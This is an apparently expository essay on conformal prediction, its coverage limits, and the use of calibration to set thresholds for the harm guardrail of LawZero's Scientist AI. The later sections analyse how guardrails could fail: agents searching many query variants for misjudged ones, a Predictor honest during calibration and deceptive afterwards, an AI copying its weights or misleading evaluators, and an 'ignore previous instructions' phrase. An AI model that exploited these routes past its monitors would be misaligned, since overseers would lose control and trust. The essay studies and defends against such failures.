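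Similar gaps appear in real data. In *Posterior Conformal Prediction*, Zhang and Candès (2026) used a random forest to predict violent crime rates in American communities from 99 features. Split conformal intervals with a 90% target covered about 90% of communities overall. Zhang and Candès then searched for the slice with the worst coverage, where a slice is the set of communities for which some weighted sum of features lies in a given range, and found coverage of about 80%. Searching many slices will find some with low coverage by chance, but methods designed for conditional coverage stayed close to 90% under the same test.

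A clinic that knows the groups in advance can easily guarantee coverage within each one by ranking each new patient only against others in the same group, as Fong and Holmes did. In the example with easy and hard patients, separate thresholds would give intervals of length 3.29 and 9.87, the same as with the exact posterior, even though the network gives every patient the same spread. But each group then has a smaller calibration set. If 20 of 100 calibration patients are hard, coverage for hard patients has a standard deviation of about six percentage points across calibration sets, compared with three for a single pooled threshold. Vovk also allows groups defined by the outcome, which matters when harmful outcomes are rare.

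### Why pointwise coverage cannot be guaranteed

Shrinking the groups until each patient has a separate guarantee does not work. Vovk proved, as did Lei and Wasserman, that a method with pointwise coverage for every possible distribution of the data gives uninformative sets wherever the features are continuous. For a numerical outcome, the expected length of the set is infinite at almost every input that has zero probability of occurring exactly. For a classifier, the set contains each label with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at almost every such input.

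The idea of the proof is easiest to see for a classifier with a 90% target. Suppose that under some distribution $P$, there is a region of feature values where the set contains a certain label $y$ with probability at most $0.9 - \gamma$, for some $\gamma > 0$. Let $B$ be a small part of that region, with probability $\eta$, and let $P'$ be a distribution that agrees with $P$ outside $B$ but gives every patient in $B$ the label $y$.

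Under $P'$, a set for a patient in $B$ covers the truth only if it contains $y$, so it must contain $y$ with probability at least 90%. But all $n$ patients in the clinic's data fall outside $B$ with probability at least $1-n\eta$, and in that case data from $P$ and $P'$ look the same. The method must therefore include $y$ with probability at least $0.9 - n\eta$ under $P$ as well. We can choose $B$ small enough that $n\eta < \gamma$, which contradicts the assumption. With 1,000 patients and a region that contains one patient in a million, the probabilities of including $y$ under $P$ and $P'$ differ by at most 0.1 percentage points.

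The same argument works for every value of a numerical outcome. The expected length of the set is the integral, over all values $y$, of the probability that the set contains $y$. If that probability is at least 90% for every real $y$, the expected length is infinite.

The noise score includes each of the ten diagnoses with probability 90% regardless of the patient, so it covers 90% of outcomes for every patient. It meets Vovk's lower bound exactly, so no classifier with guaranteed pointwise coverage and continuous features can have smaller sets on average. For numerical outcomes, Barber and colleagues describe the equivalent method, which returns the whole real line with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise.

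Zhang and Candès explain the theorem with an election forecast for Santa Clara County. No other county has exactly the same features, so without assumptions, votes elsewhere give no evidence about the vote there. The theorem does not apply when an input has a positive probability, for example when the only feature is a patient's blood type, because a clinic can collect many patients with the same input.

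The theorem also doesn't apply when we make assumptions about the data distribution. Vovk notes that useful sets with pointwise coverage exist for linear models with Gaussian noise. Lei and Wasserman construct sets whose pointwise coverage approaches the target as the data grow, provided the distribution is smooth enough. A Bayesian model makes assumptions of this kind, so its posterior can provide pointwise coverage that the conformal step cannot. But coverage at a given input then depends on how good the model and the approximation are there.

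### Every group above a certain size

Barber and colleagues ask whether it would help to require the target coverage only in groups that make up at least a share $\delta$ of the population, however those groups are defined. Ordinary conformal prediction meets this requirement if it is run with an error rate of $\alpha\delta$. If the prediction sets miss only a fraction $\alpha\delta$ of all patients, they can miss at most a fraction $\alpha$ of any group whose share is at least $\delta$.

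To get 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 20% of patients, the overall target has to rise to 98%. The hard patients then get 90% coverage, but because the network gives every patient the same spread, every interval has length 9.87, more than twice the average length that separate thresholds would give.

Their main theorem shows that one can't do essentially better. If the features are continuous, the expected length is at least

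$$\inf_{0 \le c \le 1} \; \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\; L_P(1-c\alpha\delta),$$

where $L_P(t)$ is the shortest average length with coverage $t$ that someone who knew the distribution $P$ could achieve. With $c=1$, this is the length for the stricter overall target. Smaller values of $c$ correspond to methods that sometimes return an empty set on purpose.

The proof uses a very long list of patients drawn from the population, with a share $\delta$ marked because their outcomes are the most surprising given their features. With continuous features, no two patients on the list have the same feature values, so the marked patients' values define a group. If the list were the whole population, the method would have to cover 90% of that group. A small sample from a long list looks like a sample from $P$, so the sets must be wide enough to contain most of the surprising outcomes.

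The sets can be useful again if the user restricts the groups in advance, for instance to patients within some distance of a given patient. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every sufficiently large group in this collection and give each patient the highest threshold of any group they belong to. This works well if the collection is simple relative to the number of calibration points, though computing the thresholds may be slow.

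### How the quality of the posterior affects set size

Coverage at each input depends on the posterior, so an error in the posterior can change it. *Probabilistic conformal prediction with approximate conditional validity* (Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues, 2025) bounds its method's coverage at each input using the total variation distance between the true distribution of the outcome at that input and the model's estimate.

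The definition of total variation distance gives a bound of this kind for a credible set. For the hard patients above, the distance between the network's predictive distribution and the true one is 0.32, so a nominal 90% credible interval must cover at least 58% of their outcomes, and it covers 59%.

The strongest general result on set size favours the exact posterior. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron, 2026) restates a theorem by Hoff on the score based on the posterior predictive density. Under mild conditions, no conformal procedure with the same or higher coverage has smaller sets on average than one using this score, when theories are weighted by their prior probability. The theorem concerns average size, so it is consistent with the 75% coverage for hard patients in the table. It also doesn't guarantee the smallest sets under a particular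 theory to which the prior gave little probability.

Patel and colleagues analyse a case that shows how size grows with the error. Let the true parameter θ and the data $x$ be standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$, so the exact posterior is N($\rho x$, $1-\rho^2$). A network returns N($tx$, $1-\rho^2$) instead, which means it gives the data the wrong weight. The error $\theta - tx$ has variance

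$$\kappa = 1 - 2t\rho + t^2 ,$$

and the calibrated 90% interval has length $3.29\sqrt{\kappa}$. This is smallest when $t=\rho$.

With a correlation of 0.8, the exact posterior gives a set of length 1.97. A network that responds too strongly to the data, with $t = 1.2$, gives 2.37. The length rises to 3.29 if the network's output does not depend on the data, and to 5.62 if the network has the wrong sign, with $t=-0.8$. In the last case, the clinic would get a shorter set by discarding the network and calibrating the prior.

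The coverage of credible sets before calibration is a poor predictor of their size afterwards. In the ARCH experiment, the credible sets of the two worst networks had very different coverage, but after calibration they were about the same size. A network that is equally overconfident everywhere can have credible sets with very poor coverage and still rank the candidates well. This happened in the biased-Gaussian example, where the overconfident spread did not make the calibrated sets larger.

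### Priors that give way to the data

A badly placed prior can enlarge valid sets as much as a badly computed posterior can. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues study this for a fixed predictor trained on one population and used on another. The calibration and test data both come from the new population, so coverage holds, but the predictions may be systematically too high or too low.

They put a Bayesian model on the residuals, which are the differences between outcomes and predictions. Let $\bar r$ be the average of $n$ residuals, $\sigma^2$ their variance, and N(0, $v^2$) the prior for the predictor's bias. The posterior mean of the bias is $a\bar r$, with

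$$a = \frac{v^2}{v^2 + \sigma^2/n},$$

and the score is the distance of a residual from $a\bar r$. If $a=0$, the score trusts the predictor to be unbiased. If $a=1$, it relies entirely on the observed average, which removes a constant bias but adds noise when there are few residuals.

A fixed prior always leaves part of the bias. With $v^2 = \sigma^2/n$, for instance, $a$ is one half, so half the bias remains however large it is. The robust method, RoBAS, uses a heavy-tailed prior, so that a large average residual overrides it. A simpler version estimates $v^2$ from the residuals, which gives $a = 1 - \sigma^2/(n\bar r^2)$, or zero if that is negative. With ten residuals and a variance of 1, an average of 0.2 gives $a=0$, an average of 0.5 gives $a=0.6$, and an average of 2 gives $a=0.975$. Both versions run full conformal prediction on the residuals, which preserves symmetry.

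Ashouritaklimi and colleagues trained a random forest to estimate age from face photographs of people aged 18 to 50. They then calibrated and tested it either on the same age range or on people over 50, with 300 trials each. The target coverage was 90% with 50 calibration points and about 83% with five, the highest that five points allow. The table gives average interval lengths.

| Centre of the score | Same ages, 5 points | Same ages, 50 points | Over 50, 5 points | Over 50, 50 points |
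|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.83 | 3.14 | 7.55 | 7.72 |
| Average residual | 3.28 | 3.15 | 2.67 | 2.46 |
| Posterior mean, fixed prior | 2.92 | 3.14 | 5.00 | 4.68 |
| Heavy-tailed prior (RoBAS) | 2.91 | 3.14 | 2.78 | 2.45 |

For people over 50, trusting the predictor made the intervals about three times as long as necessary, and the fixed prior removed only part of the excess. Conformalized quantile regression, which adapts the interval length to each case, still gave intervals of length 7.24 with 50 points, because its quantiles also came from the wrong age range.

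The gain over the plain average residual is small. With 50 calibration points, the two methods are practically equal in both populations. The robust prior is useful when there are very few calibration points and the predictor might be good, as in the first column.

### Approximate conditional coverage

Other methods try to improve coverage for individual patients without offering an impossible guarantee. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) calls the finite-sample results in this area less mathematically satisfying than the asymptotic ones but promising in practice.

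Localized methods give more weight to calibration patients whose features resemble the new patient's. With many features, even the nearest patients may be far away. The weights then concentrate on a few points, or on the new patient alone, and the interval becomes very long or infinite.

Zhang and Candès instead compare patients by how large the model's errors tend to be. They model the errors as a mixture of distributions, for example a narrow one for patients whose outcomes are easy to predict and a wide one for those whose outcomes are hard to predict, and estimate the probability that each patient belongs to each distribution. Two patients with very different features count as similar if these probabilities are similar.

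Using the probabilities directly would identify the new patient too precisely, and the impossibility theorem would apply again. The method therefore draws $m$ group labels at random from the new patient's probabilities and weights each calibration patient by the chance that their own probabilities would produce the same draws. Suppose the new patient is "easy" with probability 0.9, and ten draws give nine "easy" and one "hard". A calibration patient with the same probabilities then gets about 40 times the weight of one whose probabilities are 50:50. Given the draws, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ for any membership probabilities fixed in advance, even if the mixture fits the errors poorly.

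On the crime data, this method brought coverage in the worst slice close to 90% with intervals about as long as those of split conformal prediction. Two competing methods had similar coverage but longer intervals. The advantage depends on the errors falling into a few recognizable types. If the model's errors are large for patients who share nothing that the features capture, no weighting can identify those patients.

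### What a large set reveals

A large set can indicate that the model is poor. The network that missed a mode had short credible intervals, and calibration revealed the problem. Set size is a fair way to compare models on the same patients at the same target coverage, because the prediction task is then equally hard for all of them.

The size of a set doesn't show on its own whether the model has learned anything. If the ten diagnoses really are equally likely for every patient, no model can tell them apart, and even an exact posterior gives them all the same score. If a clinic breaks the ties at random, its sets have the same distribution as those from the noise score.

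The same ambiguity arises with less extreme models. The biased network from the Gaussian example, centred at 2 when outcomes follow N(0, 1), leads to an interval of length 6.56. An exact posterior for outcomes that follow N(0, 2²) leads to one of length 6.58. Better inference could halve the first interval, but only better measurements of the patients could shorten the second.

A small set is also weak evidence that a case is easy to predict. Split conformal prediction uses the same threshold for every patient, so differences in set size between patients come from the base model. The network with a uniform spread gave hard patients the same interval as easy ones, and Lei and Wasserman's disc gave the most unusual patients empty sets. Calibration detects the model's errors in aggregate, and it can give larger sets to the patients most affected only if the score already separates them from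 the rest.

The calibration data are sometimes enough to tell which interpretation is right. A plot of the biased network's signed errors would show that outcomes tend to fall below the predictions, but a bias whose sign varied between patients could look like noise.

A more direct test is to improve the inference for the same patients, for example with a long MCMC run, and recompute the scores and threshold. If the average length falls from 6.56 to 3.29, the approximation caused the extra length. If it stays near 6.58, the cause may be the model's assumptions, missing features or randomness in the outcomes, and more computation will not show which.

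## What this means for Scientist AI

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, is developing Scientist AI to make honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. The system's theories are explanations of the world at large, so no long MCMC run can check its approximate posterior over them. It also uses its predictions to screen out outputs that are too dangerous to release, so an error in the posterior can affect both an answer and the safety check on that answer.

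### Predictor, Explainer and guardrail

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of Scientist AI. Its central part is the Predictor, a network that takes a context $x$ and a statement $y$ in natural language and returns a probability $Q(y \mid x)$. The Predictor is trained to match $P_n(y \mid x)$, the exact posterior after conditioning a broad prior over theories on a fixed data set of $n$ records. Each theory is a causal model, a program that specifies how each fact about the world depends on others.

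The data set separates observations from claims. It records a measured temperature as a fact, but for a climate forecast it records only that a certain person made it. The forecast itself is a latent statement, meaning that its truth is unobserved and the Predictor has to estimate its probability.

No computer can average over every latent statement that might bear on a query. A second trained model, the Explainer, therefore proposes a few relevant ones, such as the steps of a proof sketch when the query is a mathematical conjecture. The Predictor samples their truth values from its own probabilities, and the system averages the resulting predictions over several draws. More draws reduce the sampling noise, but they can't make up for the Explainer never proposing the statement that would reveal a danger.

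Before releasing a prediction $q$, the system runs a guardrail. Let $H$ be a harmful event that the designers have specified and $c$ the context of the deployment. The guardrail uses the Predictor to compute

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and withholds the prediction if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55%, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. If the risk without an answer were 1%, the release would raise the log-odds by 3.7, which means multiplying the odds of harm by 42.

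On this scale, raising a risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts about as much as raising it from 1% to 9%. The Predictor therefore has to keep its relative error small even for very small probabilities, which is harder than getting them right to within a percentage point. Bengio and colleagues clip probabilities at some small $\varepsilon$ to avoid infinite log-odds. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.001, any increase in risk that stayed below one in 1,000 would count as zero.

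### What the paper claims for an approximate posterior

The accuracy claims depend on the assumption that, as training continues, the share of deployment queries on which $Q$ differs from $P_n$ by more than $\delta_t$ goes to zero, and so does $\delta_t$ (Assumption 4.13). Deployment queries are the ones the system receives and selects after training.

Confident mistakes therefore become rare. For example, the share of queries on which the Predictor puts a risk below 1% while the exact posterior puts it above 2% goes to zero as training continues. This follows because the error on every such query is more than one percentage point. Bengio and colleagues add that at any finite stage of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some unusual queries.

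The remaining error is handled with margins. If the guardrail must keep a risk below 1% and the Predictor's error is at most 0.4 percentage points, the guardrail should release only outputs with a predicted risk below 0.6%. With an error of one point or more, it would have to withhold everything. An absolute margin also suits a guardrail based on log-odds poorly. A predicted risk of 1.1% with an error of up to one point could mean a risk anywhere from 0.1% to 2.1%, a range of 3.1 on the log-odds scale.

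The paper doesn't explain how to measure the error of a trained Predictor. Appendix C.2, on intractable posteriors, says the accuracy guarantees hold only in the limit of enough data and computation. Short of that limit, designers should rely on risk thresholds and conservative margins, and the system should prefer to abstain when uncertainty is large. The conclusion suggests developing an explicit estimator of the error in predicted risk, so that the guardrail's threshold could adapt to it.

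The safety theorem does not require the Predictor to have converged. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. At every step of training, the probability of obtaining a dangerous Predictor is at most $C \times R$, where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar loss, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training could raise that share.

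Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, but they do not measure either number. In one example, a chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 critical turns in each user's conversation. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence. A network's errors on similar conversations are usually related, so this figure is a poor guide to $R$.

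The theorem also measures danger by $P_n$, not by what would really happen. If the data don't reveal a hazard, the exact posterior may give it a low probability, and a Predictor that matches it would count as safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the argument by itself doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agentic systems built on top of the Predictor. Conformal calibration compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so it could in principle limit honest mistakes.

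### The 2024 harm bound

In an earlier proposal, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an upper bound on the probability of harm under the unknown true theory. They relied on the worst plausible theory instead of an average.

If the data are independent draws from one source, the bound uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough observations, this theory predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. The result does not specify how many observations are enough.

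A second bound allows the data to depend on earlier data and actions. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction $a$ of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts. If $a$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound holds at all times and for every action. This is because the true theory's posterior probability has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever falling below $\delta$ times its prior.

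The clinic's trial shows what this requires of an approximate posterior. The harm here is a non-response. Each theory has a prior of one third, so for $\delta = 0.1$ the clinic can set $a$ to 0.03. After four patients, the exact posterior gives the 20% theory a probability of 0.037. This is above 0.03, so the clinic keeps that theory, and the bound on the risk of a non-response is therefore 80%.

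Suppose a network gives the 20% theory 0.01 instead and leaves the other two in proportion. The averaged risk falls only from 33.2% to 31.9%. But the 20% theory no longer qualifies, so the bound drops to 50%, even though the actual risk is 80% if that theory is true.

The 2024 bound needs accurate posterior probabilities for individual theories, including improbable ones, and a positive prior on the true theory. Bengio and colleagues note that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone, and they leave the effect of approximation error as an open problem. The 2026 guardrail is less sensitive to approximation error because it averages over theories, but the 2024 bound doesn't apply to it.

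The 2024 paper tested its guardrails in a game in which an agent chooses among ten actions and a reward above a certain level causes an explosion. There were 1,024 candidate reward vectors, few enough for exact Bayesian updating. With a large $a$, the second bound exceeded the true risk in a high proportion of cases, but it was usually too low for actions with a true risk of 50%. It succeeded mainly on less dangerous actions, so the overall success rate hid the failures that mattered most.

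### The argument for conformal calibration

Neither paper proposes conformal calibration, so how it would work in Scientist AI has to be inferred. The argument for it is that split conformal prediction keeps its coverage for any fixed score, however poor the posterior behind it. The Predictor's harm estimate can serve as such a score because the Predictor keeps no memory of earlier queries. The Explainer's random draws don't affect coverage if every query gets fresh draws under the same rule. LawZero could therefore collect queries with known outcomes and use them to set the guardrail's threshold.

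Conformal calibration can make the guardrail safe only if the outcomes are recorded and the deployment queries resemble the calibration queries. Average coverage must also be sufficient for safety, or there must be enough labelled cases of harm to calibrate on those alone.

### Outcomes that nobody can record

Some statements will be easy to check, such as a claim that it rained in Montreal on 1 January 2030. But Bengio and colleagues class the intentions, thoughts and beliefs of agents as unobservable, and no record will show which causal model of the world is correct. A conformal set for such statements would have no real labels to calibrate on, and if it were calibrated on simulated labels, its coverage guarantee would hold only in the simulated world.

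One reply is that the guardrail needs labels only for harm, which the designers can define in terms of visible events. This works for some harms, such as a system copying its weights to an outside server. It works less well for another of the paper's examples, in which the system misleads its evaluators about its intentions.

Even when harms are visible, the designers can't directly check the guardrail's prediction of how much a release would increase the risk. The system either releases an output or withholds it, so no record contains both outcomes. The designers could estimate the average effect by withholding some outputs at random, as in a drug trial. They could instead calibrate the risk of harm after a release, without comparing it to the risk after withholding, but they would then have outcomes only for outputs that the guardrail let through. Human reviewers could judge the withheld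 outputs, but the guarantee would then apply to the reviewers' judgements rather than to actual harm.

Records of harm can also be wrong. In the 2024 paper, one theory is about harm that occurs and another is about harm that someone records. The data cannot favour either theory as long as recording works, but they tend to favour the theory about records if it fails. Conformal calibration has the same weakness, because its labels are records.

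Another reply is to calibrate against the exact posterior instead of the world. The statement "the posterior probability of $y$ is below 1%" is true or false given the data, even if $y$ is about someone's intentions. But checking it requires computing the posterior exactly, which is possible only for very small models.

Another option would be to compare the Predictor's quick answer with the average from a much longer run of the Explainer on the same query. The labels would require only computing time. With 999 comparisons, the largest gap would bound the gap for the next similar query with probability 99.9%. The guardrail could then use that largest gap as a calibrated margin when it relies on the quick answer. These comparisons would not detect an error that both answers share, such as one that arises because the Explainer never proposes a particular latent statement.

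### Queries chosen by an agent

Assumption 4.13 concerns the queries the system receives in deployment, so a change in who asks could affect the Predictor's accuracy as well as its calibration. Suppose the Predictor badly underestimates the harm for one in 100,000 typical queries. An ordinary user will almost never send such a query. But if an agent tries 300,000 versions of a forbidden request, and each independently has the same one-in-100,000 chance of getting through, the agent has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

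The 2024 paper raises this concern in asking how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. The 2026 paper leaves adversarial queries out of scope but expects the system to have some resistance to them. For instance, the system treats "ignore previous instructions" only as a record that someone wrote those words. This may stop an attacker from giving the Predictor orders, but it doesn't stop a search for queries the Predictor gets wrong.

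A Predictor that gives honest estimates during calibration and dishonest ones afterwards would also defeat the guarantee. Since it has no memory, it could do this only if something in the query, such as the date, distinguished the two periods. The queries would then no longer be exchangeable, and good results during calibration would not rule out the deception.

Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a change in the mix of queries, except for errors in the estimated weights. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for a guardrail on AI agents that operate phones. It weights each calibration action by how common its app is in deployment relative to calibration. It also caps the weights, and capping lowered coverage in Mittal and Gupta's robot experiment. Weights based on apps also don't correct for an attacker who changes the requests within an app without changing how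 often people use it.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits the agent instead. It uses data collected under a safe policy to set a parameter that governs the distribution of the agent's actions. This could suit an agent that LawZero builds and controls, but LawZero can't set such a parameter for an outside attacker.

Online conformal methods do not need exchangeability. Mittal and Gupta cite Gibbs and Candès (2021) for this approach, which adjusts the error level after every outcome. If $\alpha$ is the target error rate and $\alpha_t$ the level in use at query $t$, the update is

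$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next sets larger. Adding up the updates over $T$ queries gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The level can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the set contains every outcome and can't miss, and above 1 it is empty and always misses. The right-hand side therefore shrinks as $T$ grows, even if an adversary chooses the queries. With a target of 0.1%, a starting level equal to the target and a step size of 0.01, about 100,000 queries guarantee an average error within 0.1 percentage points of the target.

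This guarantee suits frequent, minor errors better than catastrophes. The method adjusts only after a miss, so it doesn't prevent the first one, and it needs feedback on each outcome reasonably soon. It also controls only the average miss rate over time, so an adversary could concentrate the misses on harmful queries.

### Harm in one query out of 1,000

Suppose one query in 1,000 leads to harm. For each query, the conformal procedure returns a set containing "harm", "no harm", both or neither. A procedure that always returns only "no harm" has 99.9% coverage but misses every query that leads to harm.

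A target of 99% or even 99.9% does not rule this out. A target of 99.99% would force the sets to include "harm" for at least 90 of the 100 harmful queries. But if the Predictor could not tell harmful queries from harmless ones, it would have to include "harm" for most of the harmless queries too. LawZero also cannot demand the target rate for every individual query, because without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee that rate and still produce useful sets.

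The fix is to calibrate on harmful cases alone, which is possible because Vovk allows groups to be defined by outcome. The guardrail takes $m$ past queries that led to harm, finds the lowest predicted risk among them, and withholds every new output whose predicted risk is at least that high. If a new harmful query is exchangeable with the past ones and there are no ties, the guardrail misses it with probability $1/(m+1)$, by the usual rank argument.

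With 19 harmful cases, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below 5% without withholding everything. Guaranteeing 0.1% requires 999 cases. At one harm per 1,000 queries, LawZero would have to label about 19,000 random queries to find 19 harmful ones, and about a million to find 999.

The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 cases, the true miss rate has a 14% chance of exceeding 10%. LawZero would need 59 independent cases to be 95% confident that the true miss rate is at most 5%.

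The Predictor's quality determines how many harmless outputs the guardrail withholds. Suppose its harm estimates, on the log-odds scale, follow one normal distribution among harmful queries and another among harmless ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the result for a large calibration set.

| Distance between the two centres | Harmless outputs withheld at a 5% miss rate | Harmless outputs withheld at a 0.1% miss rate |
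|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9% | 18% |
| 2 | 36% | 86% |
| 0 | 95% | 99.9% |

A Predictor that can't distinguish harmful queries from harmless ones at all still meets the target by withholding nearly every output. Even in the best case in the table, only about one in eleven withheld outputs would have led to harm, because harmless queries are much more common.

Developers could create harmful test cases instead of waiting for real ones. Feng and colleagues' benchmark contains 150 harmful phone tasks written by people. If developers used all 150 for calibration and treated each task as one data point, the lowest miss rate they could guarantee would be about 0.7%. But the guarantee would only cover the kinds of harmful tasks those writers invent, and real attackers may think of others. For a harm that has never happened, such as an AI system escaping human control, developers have only invented cases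 to use.

A miss rate per query also doesn't tell us how often misses occur together. In the chatbot example, harm requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 turns of one conversation. With a 5% miss rate per turn, the chance of missing all 100 would be negligible if the errors were independent, but could be as high as 5% if they always occurred together. Calibrating on whole conversations would solve this, but would require 19 harmful conversations instead of 19 harmful turns.

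Small increases in risk can also add up. If 1,000 releases each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.01 and the increases are additive, a risk of one in a million grows to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable releases could together have a larger effect, and write that a concrete deployment would require establishing how the change from each release relates to the total change.

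### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control limits an average loss instead of the rate at which sets miss the truth. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a setting $\lambda$ that makes a system more cautious as it increases. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration case $i$. It must never increase with $\lambda$ and never exceed a known maximum $B$. The method uses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

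$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

If the cases are exchangeable and the most cautious setting always keeps the loss at or below $\alpha$, the expected loss on a new case is at most $\alpha$. If we knew the new case's loss function, we could choose the smallest $\lambda$ that kept the average loss over all $n+1$ cases at or below $\alpha$. The new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at that setting would be at most $\alpha$. The actual method replaces the unknown loss with the maximum $B$, so it chooses a setting at least as cautious. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

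In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues limited the share of polyp pixels that a model missed in medical images. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the missed share averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Every image contained polyp pixels that the model could miss, so the problem of rare harm did not arise.

In CORA, a model called the Guardian gives a risk score to each action the phone agent proposes. The phone carries out the action only if the score is at or below a threshold. The loss is 1 if the action is harmful and the phone carries it out, and 0 otherwise. CORA picks the highest threshold that keeps the calibrated loss within a budget, such as 1%.

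This guardrail has the same problem as the set that always contains only "no harm". If one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful, a system that never intervenes has an expected loss of 0.1%, well within the budget. With 9,999 calibration actions, ten of them harmful, carrying out every action gives a calibrated loss of 11/10,000, or 0.11%, so the method would let every action through.

Feng and colleagues say a 1% budget ensures that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. Their formula guarantees something weaker, because it averages over all proposed actions, including those the phone never carries out. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions and the phone carries out 100, ten of those 100 could be harmful, which is 1% of the proposed actions but 10% of the autonomous ones.

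A budget can be useful if it is well below the natural rate of harm. To stop 95% of harms that occur once in 1,000 actions, the budget would have to be 0.005%. The formula needs at least 19,999 calibration actions to meet this budget, and about 20 of them would be harmful. So risk control needs about as much data as calibrating on harmful cases alone.

The advantage of conformal risk control is that it can take severity into account. The loss could be the amount of money lost or the number of people harmed, as long as it has a maximum. But the formula has to allow for the next case having that maximum loss. If an ordinary harm counts as 0.001 and the worst catastrophe as 1, the lowest limit on expected loss that 999 calibration cases can support is 0.001, which would allow an ordinary harm on every query.

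Risk control also assumes that more caution never increases the loss. Bengio and colleagues similarly assume in their guardrail that withholding an answer is safe, and they say that contexts where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis. For example, someone who asks for first aid after a poisoning may come to harm if the system doesn't answer.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the loss is not monotone, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. They suggest replacing the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee if the most cautious setting keeps the loss within the target, which it may not do if silence is sometimes dangerous. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two steps, showing that monotone losses make the method stable and that stability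 gives risk control. A method that is stable for some other reason could therefore still control the risk.

### Recalibrating after deployment

Suppose LawZero deploys a guarded Predictor, records which outputs led to harm, and uses the records to reset the guardrail's threshold. This might seem to conflict with a central rule of the design, Requirement 3.36 of the 2026 paper, which forbids any training signal that rewards or selects a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. The rule covers the training objective, the updates and the choice among saved versions of the network. It is meant to keep training from favouring Predictors that steer the world.

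| Use of the recorded harms | Does it fit Requirement 3.36? |
|---|---|
| Reset the guardrail's threshold and leave the Predictor unchanged | Apparently yes |
| Keep whichever of two Predictors led to less harm | No |
| Fine-tune the current Predictor to cause less harm | No |
| Add the records to the data set for a later training run | Yes, as ordinary observations |

The first answer is an inference, because the paper doesn't discuss conformal recalibration. The threshold is part of the code around the Predictor, and resetting it neither changes the network nor chooses between networks. Bengio and colleagues leave it to this code to avoid unsafe actions, provided it follows explicit, audited criteria (Requirement 5.19). A conformal threshold comes from a short formula, so it should be easy to audit. Their examples of acceptable criteria include calibration metrics on the fixed data set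 and static test suites. The examples don't include outcomes collected after deployment, but Bengio and colleagues don't claim the list is complete.

The other three answers follow more directly from the paper, which explicitly rules out choosing among saved versions by their error after deployment and allows later observations only in a new, enlarged data set. Developers could break the rule without noticing by repeatedly retraining the Predictor and keeping the version whose deployment record allowed the loosest threshold. They would then be selecting by consequences, even though harm appeared nowhere in the training code.

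Training the network through the calibration step is riskier still. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) does this by optimizing a model and its risk control together, for example to reduce false alarms in tumour images while limiting missed tumours. Training on a fixed set of old images doesn't use the consequences of deployment. But Scientist AI's training objective must have the exact posterior as its only minimum, and an objective that rewards useful decisions may have other minima. The method would also violate Requirement 3.36 if its loss were harms from deployment.

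*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states the usual assumption in conformal prediction that the model stays fixed and that the calibration and test cases are exchangeable given its training data. So if LawZero adds a recorded harm to the next Predictor's training data, it can't also use that record to calibrate the next guardrail. With only 19 recorded harms, choosing how to use each one is difficult.

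Changing the threshold also changes which outputs reach users. Records from the previous guardrail contain no outcomes for the outputs it withheld, so they can't show whether a looser threshold would be safe. LawZero could decide only ever to tighten the threshold, but then recalibration could never correct a guardrail that withholds too much.
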